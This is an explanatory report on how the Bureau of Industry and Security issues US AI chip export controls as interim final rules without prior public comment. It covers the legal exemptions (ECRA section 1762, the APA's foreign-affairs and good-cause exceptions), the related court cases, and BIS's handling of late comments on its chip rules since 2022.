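# National security exemptions from public comment in US AI chip export controls

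## AI chip export controls and the public comment process

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge out of the country. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit who can obtain the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, writes these technical rules, which include numerical limits on a chip's computing speed. Those limits determine which products Nvidia, AMD and other designers can sell to China without permission.

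Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take public comment before the rule binds anyone. Congress exempted export controls from that procedure, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published nearly all of its chip rules in final form, effective immediately or within weeks, and invited comment afterwards. This raises the question of what check remains on an agency when its technical limits on AI bind before the public has seen the reasons for them.

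### Licenses, classification numbers and the reach of the rules

BIS changes chip controls by amending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and require a license to export them. The license requirement can also apply to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another), transfers between parties within a foreign country, and some goods that foreign factories make with US technology or equipment. Coverage of these foreign-made goods matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading American-designed chips.

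According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the EAR, and reaffirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on one in a foreign data center. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest of the chip rules, restricts that practice. It uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier BIS rules used "AI", as Executive Order 14434 now directs.

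Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, in which 3 means electronics, A means physical goods, and 090 identifies the particular entry. Codes for software have a D in place of the A, and codes for technology (know-how) have an E. BIS created 3A090 in October 2022, together with 4A090, which covers computers and circuit assemblies that contain such chips (BIS 2022).

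An exporter classifies a chip by comparing its specifications with the performance parameters in the entry. Under the 2022 text, a chip that met the 3A090 parameters needed a license for China. A less powerful chip could fall under entry 3A991, which requires a license on anti-terrorism grounds for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. The 3A090 parameters could therefore determine whether an ordinary commercial sale to China needed a license.

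Some controls depend instead on the buyer or the use. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations for which exporters need a license. It also writes end-use controls, which apply when an exporter has "knowledge" of what the buyer will do with the goods. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one such control in the November 2026 rule. An exporter needs a license to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will be used in a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

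A license requirement obliges the exporter to apply for permission, and BIS and other agencies approve or refuse the application under a stated review policy. Under a presumption of denial, reviewers refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. In October 2022, BIS applied a presumption of denial to most applications to send advanced chips to China.

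BIS's estimate suggests that a presumption of denial deters some companies from applying for a license. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and comparable chips to case-by-case review, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default.

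### How an ordinary federal rule takes shape

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets the default procedure for making federal rules, called notice and comment.

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with its legal authority and the text or substance of what it plans. Federal courts have also expected it to disclose the important data behind the proposal. People whom the rule would affect get a warning and something definite to argue with.
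2. Anyone may send written comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. The purpose is partly fairness and partly information, since companies and outside experts often know of costs, technical errors and loopholes that agency staff have missed.
3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones, roughly those that would give it reason to change the rule if they were right. It can reject an objection, but it has to explain why on the record.
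4. The agency publishes the final rule with a preamble, the explanatory text that gives its reasons. The final version may differ from the proposal, though only in ways that the public could have foreseen. A bigger change calls for a new notice.
5. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, which leaves time to comply or to ask a court to intervene.
6. Someone whom the rule harms can sue. A court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its legal authority, ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence.

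A judge tests an agency's reasoning against a record that consists largely of public comments and the agency's answers to them. If the agency skips the proposal and comment period, the court has less to examine, even in cases it is allowed to hear. The full procedure often takes a year or more for a contested rule, however. A proposal also reveals what the government plans to restrict, and chip buyers could stockpile before the restrictions take effect.

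An interim final rule is a binding rule that an agency issues without proposing it first. The agency takes comments while the rule is in force and may revise it later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its October 2022 rule was exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requirements for a notice of proposed rulemaking, public participation and a delayed effective date. It cited an exemption in the Export Control Reform Act and the APA's exclusion for military and foreign affairs functions. BIS still had to publish the rule with a preamble, and it chose to request comments as well.

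Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) shows both procedures in the November 19, 2026 issue of the Federal Register. The Securities and Exchange Commission proposed simpler disclosure of executive pay and took comments on the draft until January 19, 2027. Two other agencies published proposals with the same deadline, one on health care fraud and one on banks' checks of their customers. The Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule that halves the time hospitals and insurers have to answer a patient's request for records. That rule takes effect two months after publication, and hospitals have until July 2027 to comply. BIS's rule on remote access to chips also had a comment deadline of January 19, 2027, but it took effect on the day it was published, so exporters had to comply with it while they prepared their comments.

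### The main chip rules since 2022

Eight rules make up the core of the record:

- October 2022: BIS created ECCN 3A090 and a license requirement for advanced chips bound for China.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the chip thresholds and extended the license requirement beyond China.
- April 2024: BIS corrected and clarified its October 2023 rules.
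- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought more foreign-made products under US control.
- January 15, 2025: BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set worldwide license requirements for AI chips and for some AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
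- January 16, 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) made chip factories and packaging firms presume that certain advanced chips fall under 3A090 unless they can show otherwise.
- January 2026: BIS moved H200-class chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access to chips, added license requirements for five countries and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

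Seven of the eight were interim final rules. The January 2026 rule was a final rule that took effect on publication, with no request for comments.

The chip rules took effect anywhere from immediately to about a month after release. BIS released the first rule on October 7, 2022. Its restrictions on chipmaking equipment applied immediately and those on advanced chips 14 days later, according to that day's BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The October 2023 rule took effect a month after release, on November 17, and comments were due on December 18, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023). Exporters had six days to read the April 2024 corrections before they took effect, and the document was 186 pages long, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Rule to Update, Correct Chip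 Controls* (2024).

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies the most time to comply, about four months for most of its provisions. But Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) lists May 15, 2025 as both the compliance date and the comment deadline. A company that commented on the last day would have had to start complying that same day, before BIS could have responded to its objections.

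In at least one case, BIS addressed comments submitted after it had issued a rule. It used its October 2023 rule to respond to comments on the October 2022 chip controls, which had been in force throughout.

### Secret criteria, thin reasons and late comment

Complaints about openness in this field tend to mix three separate problems. An agency can keep a criterion secret, publish it with little explanation of why it was chosen, or publish it too late for anyone to comment before it takes effect. The thresholds in the chip rules are public, so the complaint about secrecy mostly doesn't apply to them. Complaints about thin explanations and late comment are more accurate, and both can apply to the same rule.

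BIS is more likely to act in secret when it deals with one company at a time. In an October 2022 press release, it mentioned a series of company-specific restrictions, imposed in the preceding months, on chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". It also referred to "less public regulatory, legal, and enforcement actions". The terms of such restrictions are not published in the Federal Register, so competitors and outside researchers may learn them only if the company or the government discloses them.

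BIS gave little explanation for the chip thresholds in its January 2026 rule. The rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing speed in the controls) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In the preamble, BIS named the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as chips that qualify and cited general aims such as maintaining US technological superiority. It gave no calculation to show why the TPP limit should be 21,000 rather than 15,000 or 30,000. The named chips suggest that BIS set the thresholds to fit products already on the market, but BIS did not say so. Urgency is a weak excuse for this omission, since an agency can publish a fuller explanation after a rule takes effect. The need to protect intelligence sources might be a better one.

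Taking comments after a rule takes effect is a problem even when the agency fully explains its reasons. In October 2022 BIS asked the public "whether a broader or different scope of control is warranted" for advanced chips. The comment period closed on December 12, more than seven weeks after the chip controls took effect. The data center control of November 2026 applies above 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, and Morrison Foerster advised industry to consider commenting on that threshold and on the method for adding up linked data centers. Both were already law by the time a company could act on the advice. Only a proposed rule, or a longer delay before the rule took effect, would have let the comments arrive first, however much explanation BIS gave.

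It is somewhat unclear who would weigh those comments on the same rule. BIS issued the rule and receives the comments in its docket, but its press release described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy (BIS, 2026). The officials who read an objection to the 12,000,000 figure may therefore not be the ones who chose it.

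## The laws that exempt export controls from public comment

Federal law gives BIS three possible grounds for issuing a chip rule without proposing it first. Two are in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and are open to any agency: an exclusion for military and foreign affairs functions, and an exception for when the agency finds good cause to skip comment. The third is section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which applies only to export controls. Section 1762 requires the least explanation from BIS, and it was the only ground BIS cited in its January 2026 rule on the Nvidia H200.

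| Exemption | What the agency must show | Can a court test the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Good cause, 5 U.S.C. 553(b)(B) | That comment is impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, in a finding printed with the rule | Yes |
| Foreign affairs, 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1) | That the rule involves a military or foreign affairs function; no printed finding required | Yes, though courts disagree about the test |
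| Section 1762, 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) | That it is acting under ECRA | Rarely, because section 1762 also switches off the APA's judicial review provisions |

### Good cause

An agency that claims good cause must publish its finding and a brief statement of reasons with the rule, and a court can review whether those reasons are adequate. Roughly, comment is impracticable when waiting for it would keep the agency from doing its job in time, unnecessary when the rule is so minor that few people would want to comment, and contrary to the public interest when advance notice would itself cause harm. Migala (2024) notes in *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception* that a federal appeals court, in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), described the good cause exemption as one for emergencies.

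The Commerce Department used this exemption on the day its H200 rule took effect. In a rule published in the January 15 issue of the Federal Register (2026), the department removed old regulations on using government mail to help find missing children. One section named a contact person who had since died, and another called for a report by June 30, 1987. The department found public comment unnecessary because the change was uncontroversial and comments could not have justified keeping the provisions. It separately justified making the change immediately by saying that the outdated text could confuse people.

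In its H200 rule, which begins on the same page, BIS made no finding of good cause and did not explain why comment would have been impracticable or harmful. The department therefore gave a fuller reason for skipping comment on obsolete mail regulations than on the sale of advanced chips to China.

BIS would probably have found it harder to justify a good-cause finding for the H200 rule than for the original chip controls of October 2022. Advance notice of a new restriction lets buyers stockpile, but the H200 rule loosened a restriction, so notice would have given Chinese buyers a reason to wait. BIS would have needed to point to some other harm, such as lost sales or damage to trade talks.

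### The foreign-affairs exemption

The APA excludes a rule from its notice-and-comment section "to the extent that" the rule involves US military or foreign affairs functions. The agency can then skip the proposal, the comment period and the 30-day delay before the rule takes effect, and it does not have to publish a finding. But anyone with standing to sue under the APA can dispute whether the rule involves such a function, and the court decides.

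Courts alternate between two tests for the foreign affairs exemption, according to *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026). Both come from congressional committee reports on the 1946 bill that became the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the consequences test, the government must show that public rulemaking would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences". Under the subject-matter test, a court asks whether the rule "clearly and directly" involves a foreign affairs function.

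The choice of test could decide a case about chips. A rule that limits chip sales to China plainly concerns relations with a foreign government, so it has a good chance of being exempt under the subject-matter test. The consequences test would require the government to show that the comment process itself would cause harm abroad, which is often harder to prove.

#### Yassini, Rajah and the consequences test

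The consequences test entered the case law through the Iranian hostage crisis. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the Carter administration tightened immigration rules for Iranians in the United States. An Iranian national challenged one of the resulting directives in *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the directive under both the good-cause and the foreign-affairs exemptions, treating the two questions as one because the public interest at stake was foreign affairs.

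The Ninth Circuit also warned that the exemption would become "distended" if it covered the immigration service's actions generally, because nearly every immigration decision affects a foreign citizen. The court used the Senate report's phrase about undesirable consequences to limit the exemption.

*Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008) has the fullest account of what such consequences might be. After the September 11 attacks, the government required certain noncitizen men over 16 to register and give fingerprints. The Second Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court based in New York, rejected the claim that the program needed public comment first. As Donohue recounts, it gave three reasons:

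- The government might have to reveal sensitive intelligence to explain why it saw some of a country's citizens as a threat.
- A public debate over why those citizens were dangerous might damage relations with their governments.
- The process would be slow, and would weaken the country's ability to gather intelligence and prepare for an attack.

The intelligence argument applies best to chip controls, because explaining a performance threshold honestly might mean disclosing what US agencies know about the computers in a Chinese weapons laboratory. The argument about damaged relations is weaker, because BIS makes its accusations in public anyway. In the preamble to the October 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. Inviting comments on the rule would have added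 little to the offense caused by those statements. The argument about delay is stronger for a new restriction than for a relaxation.

Some courts have asked for evidence of these harms. *Zhang v. Slattery* (1995) concerned a 1990 interim rule on asylum for people who feared forced abortion or sterilization under China's family planning policies. The Second Circuit found "no record evidence" that taking comments on the rule would have had undesirable consequences. The subject had already been at the center of a national debate for more than six months, and the court could not see what further harm a comment period would do. Chip controls on China have also been debated openly for years, so a court that followed *Zhang* might reject the government's claim of harm for the same reason.

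#### The subject-matter test

The Court of International Trade, which hears customs and tariff disputes, rejected the consequences test in *Mast Industries v. Regan* (1984). The case concerned customs rules that implemented limits on textile imports under agreements with other countries. The court pointed out that the Senate report had offered "undesirable consequences" only as an example. It asked instead whether the subject was clearly and directly a foreign affairs function, and held that it was.

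Within about a year, the appeals court above it returned to the consequences test in another textile case and reached a similar result. It accepted that 30 days' notice of new import quotas would worsen the market disruption the quotas were meant to control. The argument for acting without notice on chips is similar, since buyers might rush to import them before a deadline.

The Second Circuit has since combined the tests. It first asks whether a rule clearly concerns foreign affairs, and looks for undesirable consequences only if the answer is no, according to Migala. Several other appeals courts have not taken a position.

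#### Cases since 2018

Recent rulings have mostly gone against the government. In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018), an asylum case, the Ninth Circuit held that an agency cannot skip public comment merely by asserting that a rule may affect negotiations. In *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020), a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that an interim final rule on asylum needed prior comment even though it touched on foreign affairs and national sovereignty.

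The *Section 301 Cases* (2022) are closer to chip controls because they concerned tariffs the president had ordered on Chinese goods in a trade dispute. The Court of International Trade said judges should read the exemption narrowly and grant it "reluctantly". The government had to explain how public comment would cause harm abroad, and the existence of talks with China did not alone justify the exemption.

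In *E.B. v. Department of State* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the State Department could not use the foreign-affairs exemption for a visa rule. By its own count, the department had used the exemption for visa rules 220 times since 1946. The court rejected the consequences test, partly because the good-cause exemption already covers rules for which public comment would do harm, so a foreign-affairs exemption limited to those cases would add nothing. It applied the subject-matter test instead and consulted a 1945 dictionary to define "foreign affairs." In a later ruling on legal fees, the court acknowledged that the law was unclear and that the department's long practice bore on whether its position had been reasonable.

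The government still wins some of these cases. In *Roe v. Mayorkas* (2023), a federal court in Massachusetts accepted the exemption for immigration measures that followed the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. The court saw no need to look for specific consequences when a rule involved core foreign policy.

*Washington v. Department of State* (2020) is the most relevant recent case on exports, but it is weak authority. Several states challenged State and Commerce Department rules on 3D-printed firearms. A federal court in Seattle held that the foreign-affairs exemption did not apply, mainly because it saw no evidence that public comment would provoke undesirable consequences. The Ninth Circuit vacated that ruling in 2021 without deciding whether the exemption applied. Migala reads the Ninth Circuit's opinion as a strong hint that the court would have found that it did.

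#### How broad should the exemption be?

Donohue approves of APA review of national security agencies and describes a long trend toward a narrower exemption. Migala, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks the courts have misread the law. His argument rests on drafts of the 1946 act. The January 1945 version covered matters that "directly involved" a military, naval or diplomatic function. By May, the drafters had removed "directly" and replaced "diplomatic" with the broader "foreign affairs". Courts that require a direct connection are therefore restoring a requirement that the drafters removed.

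Migala would let established subjects, such as visas and exports, qualify for the exemption more or less automatically, and save close scrutiny for agencies that use it in unusual ways. He found six cases between 1946 and 1979 that dealt with the exemption in substance, and the government lost on the exemption in one of them. By the end of 2023 there were around 40 such cases, seven of them from the previous three years.

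The drafting history does undercut the word "directly", but it is less helpful on how to treat rules that are partly about foreign affairs and partly about a large domestic industry, as the chip rules are. The drafters of 1946 kept the phrase "to the extent that", which a court could read to mean that some parts of a rule need comment and others do not. The case law so far gives little guidance on how to divide a chip rule that way.

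In the State Department's *Determination* of March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio classed all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders as a foreign affairs function. In *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* (2025), the law professors Claussen and Meyer expect courts to reject this classification. They note that in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

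The declaration made little difference to chip exports. *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) cites a former official who said Commerce already had an exemption under ECRA. The official thought the declaration could matter more to a different BIS office, which restricts imports of certain Chinese connected cars and drones. That office acts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on economic emergencies that has no APA exemption. BIS may therefore have to defend a rule on Chinese cars under the contested foreign-affairs tests, which a rule on chip exports to China avoids.

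### From the 1979 act to section 1762

Section 13 of the Export Administration Act of 1979 excluded functions exercised under the act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. But it also contained a statement, preserved in the U.S. Code, that Congress intended BIS's predecessors, "to the extent practicable," to issue all export controls in proposed form, with a meaningful opportunity for public comment before the controls took effect.

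The statement also covered urgent rules. If a control had to take effect immediately, Congress wanted the agency to take comments afterwards and reissue the regulation in final form once it had "fully considered" them. This is roughly the procedure for an interim final rule, with the important addition that the agency was supposed to issue a final rule afterwards.

An exporter would have struggled to enforce this preference for proposed rules, because Congress had stated only an intention, with an exception for whatever was impracticable, and had excluded the APA's review provisions in the same section. Even so, the 1979 act treated a proposed rule as the usual way to make an export control and an immediate rule as a departure from the norm.

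The 1979 act was temporary. After it expired for the last time in August 2001, presidents kept the export regulations in force under IEEPA. Because IEEPA has no exemption from public comment, BIS relied on the APA's exclusion for military and foreign affairs functions. In February 2015, for example, it cited that exclusion when it added four Chinese organizations involved with supercomputers to the Entity List without first proposing the change. It also said that advance notice would have given the organizations an incentive to obtain US goods before the restrictions began.

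ECRA replaced most of the 1979 act in 2018 and gave export controls a permanent exemption again. Under section 1762(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, functions exercised under the law "shall not be subject to" several APA sections, including section 553, on rulemaking, and sections 701 through 706, on judicial review. The law makes exceptions for certain penalty proceedings, in which the accused company is entitled to a hearing.

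The wording of the exemption is nearly the same as in 1979, but section 1762 has no counterpart to the statement about proposed rules. Elsewhere in ECRA, Congress authorized the Commerce Department to keep the public informed about changes in policy and regulations, which is a much smaller commitment than consulting the public before making them.

Congress left one part of the APA in place. The list in section 1762 includes sections 551 and 553 but omits section 552, which requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register. Section 552 also contains the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records. BIS can therefore issue a binding chip threshold without consulting anyone outside the government, but it must publish any general rule.

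### What BIS cites in its chip rules

The chip controls rest only partly on the foreign-affairs exemption. In October 2022, BIS cited both that exemption and section 1762, but by January 2026 it was relying on section 1762 alone. According to Migala, BIS had also used the foreign-affairs exemption earlier in 2022 for restrictions on exports to Russia.

The H200 rule cites section 1762 twice. In its account of the statute, BIS wrote that the changes "can be imposed in a final rule without prior notice and comment". Later, in a list of procedural requirements, it wrote that "this action is exempt" under section 1762 from the APA's requirements for a proposal, public participation and a delayed effective date. BIS did not mention the foreign-affairs exemption or make any finding specific to this rule, such as that comment would reveal intelligence or lead to stockpiling.

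Ten months later, BIS used almost the same words in a very different rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended a pause on restrictions for affiliates of companies on the Entity List. It too contains both references to section 1762 and gives no separate reason for skipping comment. The repetition suggests that BIS now treats the clause as standard text for any export control, whether the rule tightens a restriction, loosens one or only changes a date.

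The affiliates rule also shows how far practice has moved from the 1979 statement of intent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the underlying restrictions in September 2025 as an interim final rule and received public comments on them. When it extended the pause in November 2026, more than a year later, BIS wrote that it had not considered those comments and would do so in future rulemakings.

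BIS's short clause is lawful because section 1762 covers every function that BIS exercises under ECRA, and Congress did not require a finding in each case. A longer statement would have no additional legal effect. Citing the foreign-affairs exemption in 2022 also made little practical difference, because section 1762 would still have exempted the rule if a court had rejected that argument.

Other agencies that depended on the foreign-affairs exemption, by contrast, began to replace one-sentence assertions with detailed explanations as courts became more skeptical of it, Migala found. Some now claim good cause as well, in the hope that one argument will survive if the other fails. BIS's preambles reflect its lack of any such incentive to explain itself, since it faces little risk that a judge will ask why a particular chip rule could not wait 60 days.

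The exemption also limits what the public learns about a rule's costs. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, agencies must analyze how certain rules would affect small businesses, but only when the law requires them to propose the rule first. In the H200 rule, BIS wrote that no such analysis was required and that it had prepared none. Small chip distributors and cloud companies therefore lost both the chance to comment in advance and an analysis that might have estimated their costs.

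### Section 1758 and emerging technologies

ECRA does require public comment for one group of technologies. Section 1758 requires the president to run an ongoing process with several departments to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain existing controls. The Commerce Department then sets controls on them.

Officials who use this process have to consider how far the technology has developed in other countries, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would effectively limit its spread abroad. Chip designers and researchers would have a lot to say on these questions, and section 1758 requires a notice and comment period. The requirement is in ECRA itself, so the exemption from the APA does not remove it.

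Advanced AI chips seem well suited to section 1758, and BIS explained in one sentence why it had not used that section in October 2022. It wrote that "due to the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions", it would not publish the rule under section 1758, which would have included a comment period. The sentence appears in the preamble's discussion of chipmaking equipment, but it refers to the whole rule.

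This amounts to a claim that comment was impracticable, which is the kind of claim an agency would have to support under the good-cause exemption. BIS described the danger at length, but much of its evidence concerned long-running activity. For example, it noted that it had put Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List in 2015, 2019 and 2021. That history is a good argument for controls, but weaker evidence that the government could not have spent two months taking comments in 2022.

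The risk of stockpiling during a comment period would have been a better reason for BIS to restrict equipment immediately, and chips after only 14 days, than its general reference to China's actions. But that risk applies to almost any new export control, including those for which Congress required comment in section 1758. Congress evidently thought consultation was sometimes worth the risk.

Urgency is also a weaker reason to skip public comment once initial controls are in force. When BIS revised the chip thresholds in October 2023, the original controls had been in force for about a year, and BIS could have kept them while it took comments on the new thresholds. It could therefore no longer argue that waiting would leave China with unrestricted access to advanced chips. Buyers might still have rushed to purchase chips that the revision was about to restrict, so the case for taking comments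 first was not overwhelming.

The government can avoid the comment requirement in section 1758 by using sections 1753 and 1754 of the same law, which give the Commerce Department general powers over exports without requiring it to consult the public first. BIS cited both sections in the H200 rule. As long as BIS can use them to control the same chips, it has to take comments before imposing a control only when the government decides to treat the technology as "emerging" or "foundational".

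## How interim final rules work and what late comments change

Under Section 1762, BIS didn't have to ask for comments on its October 2022 chip rule. It asked anyway, received 43, and published its replies a year later. Those replies are the best evidence of what comments can change once a rule is in force. Companies persuaded BIS to replace an ambiguous measure of chip speed, drop a control on one kind of factory tool, and correct some plain mistakes, but nobody persuaded it to abandon a major restriction. BIS has been slow to answer later comments, and in December 2024 it was still working through those on three rules it had issued since.

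### The October 2022 rule from filing to revision

BIS wrote that the rule followed "extensive United States government consideration" of how advanced chips could help China's military. It named the departments involved for only one part of the rule, the changes to the Entity List entries of 28 Chinese organizations. The End-User Review Committee had to approve those changes. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury.

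Before the release, the Commerce Department briefed close allies, according to BIS's announcement. BIS later wrote that it had also consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry experts advise the agency. It did not explain what it asked the committees or how much of the draft they saw. The committees hold some sessions in private, so a company without a seat probably learned little from them.

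On October 7, BIS filed the rule for public inspection at the Office of the Federal Register, which posts documents a few days before printing them. Filing counts as legal notice, so a rule can bind people before it appears in the Federal Register itself. This one took effect in three steps:

- October 7: restrictions on chipmaking equipment.
- October 12: limits on how "U.S. persons", including American citizens working abroad, could support advanced chip production in China.
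- October 21: the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers, and most of the remaining changes.

The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 13, and BIS's leaders held an hour-long public briefing the same day. By then, two of the rule's three effective dates had passed. An American engineer who serviced machines at a covered Chinese factory, for example, had needed a license since October 12.

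BIS did ease the transition. Goods already on their way on October 7 could continue to their destination until November 7. A temporary general license, which companies could use without applying, ran from October 21 to April 7, 2023. It let companies based outside China and certain other countries keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test advanced chips for customers elsewhere. BIS asked the public whether to extend the license, so comments on that question could, unusually, arrive before the agency had to decide.

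Comments were due on December 12, but a week before the deadline BIS moved it to January 31, 2023, to give people more time with the rule and let them benefit from its public outreach. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chip companies, used the extra time. Its *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) is dated January 13, a month after the original deadline. Five days later, with the comment period still open, BIS published another interim rule, which extended the controls to Macau because BIS feared that buyers would divert goods through there to mainland China.

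BIS released its revisions on October 17, 2023, as two interim final rules, one covering chips and supercomputers and the other, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covering chipmaking equipment. It opened a new comment period on each. Both took effect on November 17, so the original chip controls had governed exports for almost 13 months before any change commenters had requested became law.

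### Interim rules that stay interim

The table lists the main interim final rules on chips since 2022. Where BIS extended a comment deadline, the original date is in parentheses.

| Rule | Made public | Took effect | Later compliance date | Comments due | Reply or final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip and equipment controls | Oct. 7, 2022 | Oct. 7, 12 and 21, 2022 | None | Jan. 31, 2023 (Dec. 12, 2022) | Replies in October 2023, in two new interim rules |
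| October 2023 chip rule and equipment rule | Oct. 17, 2023 | Nov. 17, 2023 | None for most provisions | Jan. 17, 2024 (Dec. 18, 2023) | Comments still under review in December 2024 |
| April 2024 corrections | Mar. 29, 2024 | Apr. 4, 2024 | None | Apr. 29, 2024 | Comments still under review in December 2024 |
| December 2024 rule on foreign-made products and memory | Dec. 2, 2024 | Dec. 2, 2024 | Dec. 31, 2024 for many provisions | Mar. 14, 2025 (Jan. 31, 2025) | Amended in January 2025, before comments closed |
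| AI Diffusion Rule | Jan. 13, 2025 | Jan. 13, 2025 | May 15, 2025 for most provisions | May 15, 2025 | Rescinded in November 2026 |
| January 2025 rule on chip factories' due diligence | Jan. 16, 2025 (publication) | Jan. 16, 2025 | Jan. 31, 2025 | Mar. 14, 2025 | Corrected in February 2025, amended in November 2026 |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | Nov. 15, 2026 | Nov. 19, 2026 | 90 days for existing data center services | Jan. 19, 2027 | Comment period still open |

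Agencies usually follow an interim final rule with a final rule that answers the comments. BIS has instead tended to revise one interim rule by issuing another. This lets it respond quickly to new technology and evasion, but a company may be commenting on text that BIS is about to replace.

The two October 2023 rules are the clearest example. The Federal Register notice *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the comment deadline to January 17, 2024. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) arrived that day, and by February the docket for the chip rule alone held 41 comments, according to BIS's entry in the Federal Register database. BIS had amended the controls twice since the deadline when it wrote, more than ten months later, that it was "still in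 the process of reviewing and responding to" the comments on both rules and on the April 2024 corrections. It planned to address them "as needed in a subsequent rule".

BIS used some of the comments before it replied to them. Companies had complained since the first round that they could not tell which Chinese factories made advanced chips, and that two exporters might reach different conclusions about the same customer. They asked BIS to publish a list. In October 2023 BIS said it generally shared this preference and promised to name more organizations over time. In December 2024 it cited the repeated requests when it added Chinese chip and equipment makers to the Entity List. The additions gave commenters much of what they wanted, but BIS warned that the list was incomplete and that exporters still had to investigate unlisted customers.

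Corrections make up a noticeable share of the record. The April 2024 rule fixed what BIS called "inadvertent errors" in the October 2023 rules, but it also made other changes. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) describes a new license exception and changes to the restrictions on US persons, and the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* also treats the rule as both an update and a correction. In February 2025, BIS (2025) corrected the license requirement in 3A090, the main entry for AI chips, eleven days after companies had to start complying with the January text. Commenters might not have caught that mistake, but a comment period would have given more readers a chance to find it before it became law.

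Agencies outside national security also leave interim rules unfinished. In *Federal Rulemaking: Agencies Could Take Additional Steps to Respond to Public Comments* (2012), GAO examined a sample of rules from 2003 through 2010. It estimated that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules, roughly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, without proposing them first. Agencies had asked for comments on 77 of the 123 such rules in the sample, but did not always respond to the comments they received. GAO found that when agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

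GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to answer these late comments, but the budget office thought new guidance was unnecessary. BIS did well with its first rule, responding to every topic it identified in the comments. Its later backlog looks more like the general pattern. The comparison is approximate because GAO sampled rules from across the government, many of them on routine matters such as payment rates. The chip controls stand out because BIS has made nearly every major change to one program this way for four years.

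### Who commented in 2022 and how BIS replied

BIS sorted the 43 comments into 78 topics in the October 2023 chip rule and another 63 in the equipment rule. It did not name the commenters in either preamble. From its summaries, they seem to have included chip and equipment companies, trade associations, logistics firms and universities worried about their Chinese students. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad. Several people supported the controls, and some wanted tougher ones. One pointed out that Americans in venture capital were helping Chinese chip firms find money and talent.

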